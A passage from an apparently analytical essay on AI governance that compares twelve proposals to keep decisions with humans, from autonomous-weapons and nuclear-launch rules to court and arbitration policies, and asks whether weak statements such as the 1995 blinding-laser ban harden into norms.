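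The laser precedent is more useful for a narrower proposal. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people and protected the lasers that armies already used. The closest equivalent would be the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, without the further restrictions it proposes on missile defences and radar-seeking munitions. The argument about proliferation would apply too, since small drones are cheap. But an army has more use for a weapon that finds and kills enemy soldiers than for one that blinds them. A software update could also turn a drone that targets vehicles into one that targets people, so a ban based on what a weapon is designed to do would be easier to evade than the laser ban.

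### Twelve proposals compared

The table applies the explanations to 12 of the proposals to reserve decisions for humans. "Vetoes" counts the people or bodies whose refusal could normally block the proposal. "Cost" means the cost to those who would have to obey the proposal.

| Proposal | Discreteness | Observability | Cost | Vetoes | Author | Instrument | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
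| Lima statement | High | Low | Low | 2 | The two governments | Published statement | Agreed |
| Nuclear funding ban | High | Low | Low | 3 | Legislators | Statute | Lapsed |
| Section 1638 | High | Low | Low | 3 | Legislators | Policy statement in a statute | Enacted |
| Shenzhen understanding | Low | Low | Unclear | 2 | The two leaders | Oral understanding | Described by one side |
| Directive 3000.09 | Low | Low | Medium | 1 | The Pentagon | Internal directive | Issued; rewrite ordered |
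| Kelly's clause on autonomous weapons | Low | Low | Low | 3 | Legislators | Statute | Not enacted by late November |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Low | Low | High | 128 | States seeking limits | Treaty | No mandate to negotiate |
| Wisconsin rule on risk scores | Medium | Medium | Low | 1 | Higher court | Precedent | Binding |
| Virginia law on risk tools | Medium | Medium | Low | 3 | Legislators | Statute | In force |
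| New York court policy | Medium | Medium | Low | 1 | Court leaders | Court policy | In force |
| Gujarat court policy | Medium | Medium | Medium | 1 | High Court | Court policy | In force |
| California ban for arbitrators | Medium | Medium | Medium | 3 | Legislators | Statute | Enacted; in force from January 2027 |

The outcomes correlate more closely with the number of parties that could veto a proposal than with its cost or who wrote it. All four rules that a single authority could issue alone were adopted. Three of the five proposals that needed approval from two legislative chambers and a president or governor became law. The treaty that needed agreement from 128 states did not reach negotiations.

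The public record probably makes this pattern look stronger than it is. Failed bills stay on that record, but a chief judge who decides against an AI policy has no reason to announce it, so most proposals rejected by one person go unseen.

Cost alone does not predict the outcomes well. Five of the seven low-cost proposals succeeded, but so did three of the four with a medium or high cost. The cost to whoever can block the rule seems to explain the outcomes better. California's law may make an AI arbitration service unusable there, but arbitrators could only lobby against it. Trial judges in Gujarat lost a convenient way to draft judgments and had no veto either. The weapons treaty is the only proposal in the table that would impose a high cost on parties who can each block it.

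Directive 3000.09 is a partial exception, since the Pentagon's leaders placed a moderate burden on their own department but kept the power to waive the senior review and to rewrite the directive.

Who writes a rule seems to affect what it contains more than whether it passes. Legislators succeeded in three of their five attempts to write rules for other people. Bodies that wrote rules for themselves mostly wrote mild ones. The form of the instrument explains the two nuclear measures in Congress well, but this explanation doesn't hold in the courts, where the Wisconsin precedent and both state laws are binding.

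The effects of discreteness and observability on a rule's success are hard to judge from this table. All five court rules rate medium on both and all succeeded, so their success could be due to either quality or to the fact that they concern courts.

Twelve cases are too few for statistics, and they are not independent. California's law on arbitrators is based partly on the courts' standard for judges, and Kelly's clause repeats much of Directive 3000.09. The ratings are also matters of judgement, and small changes to them affect the results. With the ratings in the table, low-cost proposals do slightly worse than the others. They would do slightly better (six of eight against two of three) if the cost of California's law were rated low, on the grounds that most arbitrators do not ask software to decide their cases.

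### Whether weak statements harden into norms

A weak statement may achieve more later than it does at first, because officials can come to treat it as normal and legislators or negotiators can borrow its wording. Perry's announcement on lasers was only a statement of national policy, but six weeks later much of its wording was in a treaty.

States then went further than the laser protocol required. It allows incidental blinding by lasers that attack optical equipment, and attacking such equipment was the stated purpose of the Army's rifle-mounted laser. The Pentagon cancelled that laser anyway, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its own from the market. Doswald-Beck observed in 1996 that states were following the protocol's general intent rather than its exact wording. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no state had ever used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch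 thinks the stigma of the ban may have restrained even states that never joined it. The availability of dazzlers may also explain the restraint, and the two causes are hard to separate.

Rules on AI seem to be getting stronger too. California's law on arbitrators and Kelly's clause both developed from weaker texts, and China has joined three Western governments in promising human control over nuclear launch.

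Other weak commitments have not lasted. Russia began hinting at nuclear use soon after joining the 2022 statement that a nuclear war must never be fought, and Trump's June 2026 order appears to have removed the White House framework on nuclear decisions.

A weak rule can also take the place of a stronger one. California's legislators may have dropped the requirement that judges disclose AI use because the courts already had their own standard. Governments could likewise cite the Lima statement to argue that a treaty on nuclear launch is unnecessary.

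In the clearest cases of hardening, someone with power over the people bound by the rule gave the weak text force. The Clinton administration cancelled a weapon and took its policy to Vienna, and California's legislators turned parts of a standard into law. Nobody has yet done this for the Lima statement, since section 1638 is only a policy statement and covers a later step.

Julien Thöni, president of the Geneva conference, said the next two years of talks would clarify "which weapons can be prohibited under international humanitarian law", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Another expert draft would be weak evidence that a norm was forming. If the United States or Russia gave up a particular kind of autonomous weapon before the talks ended, in an announcement like Perry's, that would be much stronger evidence.
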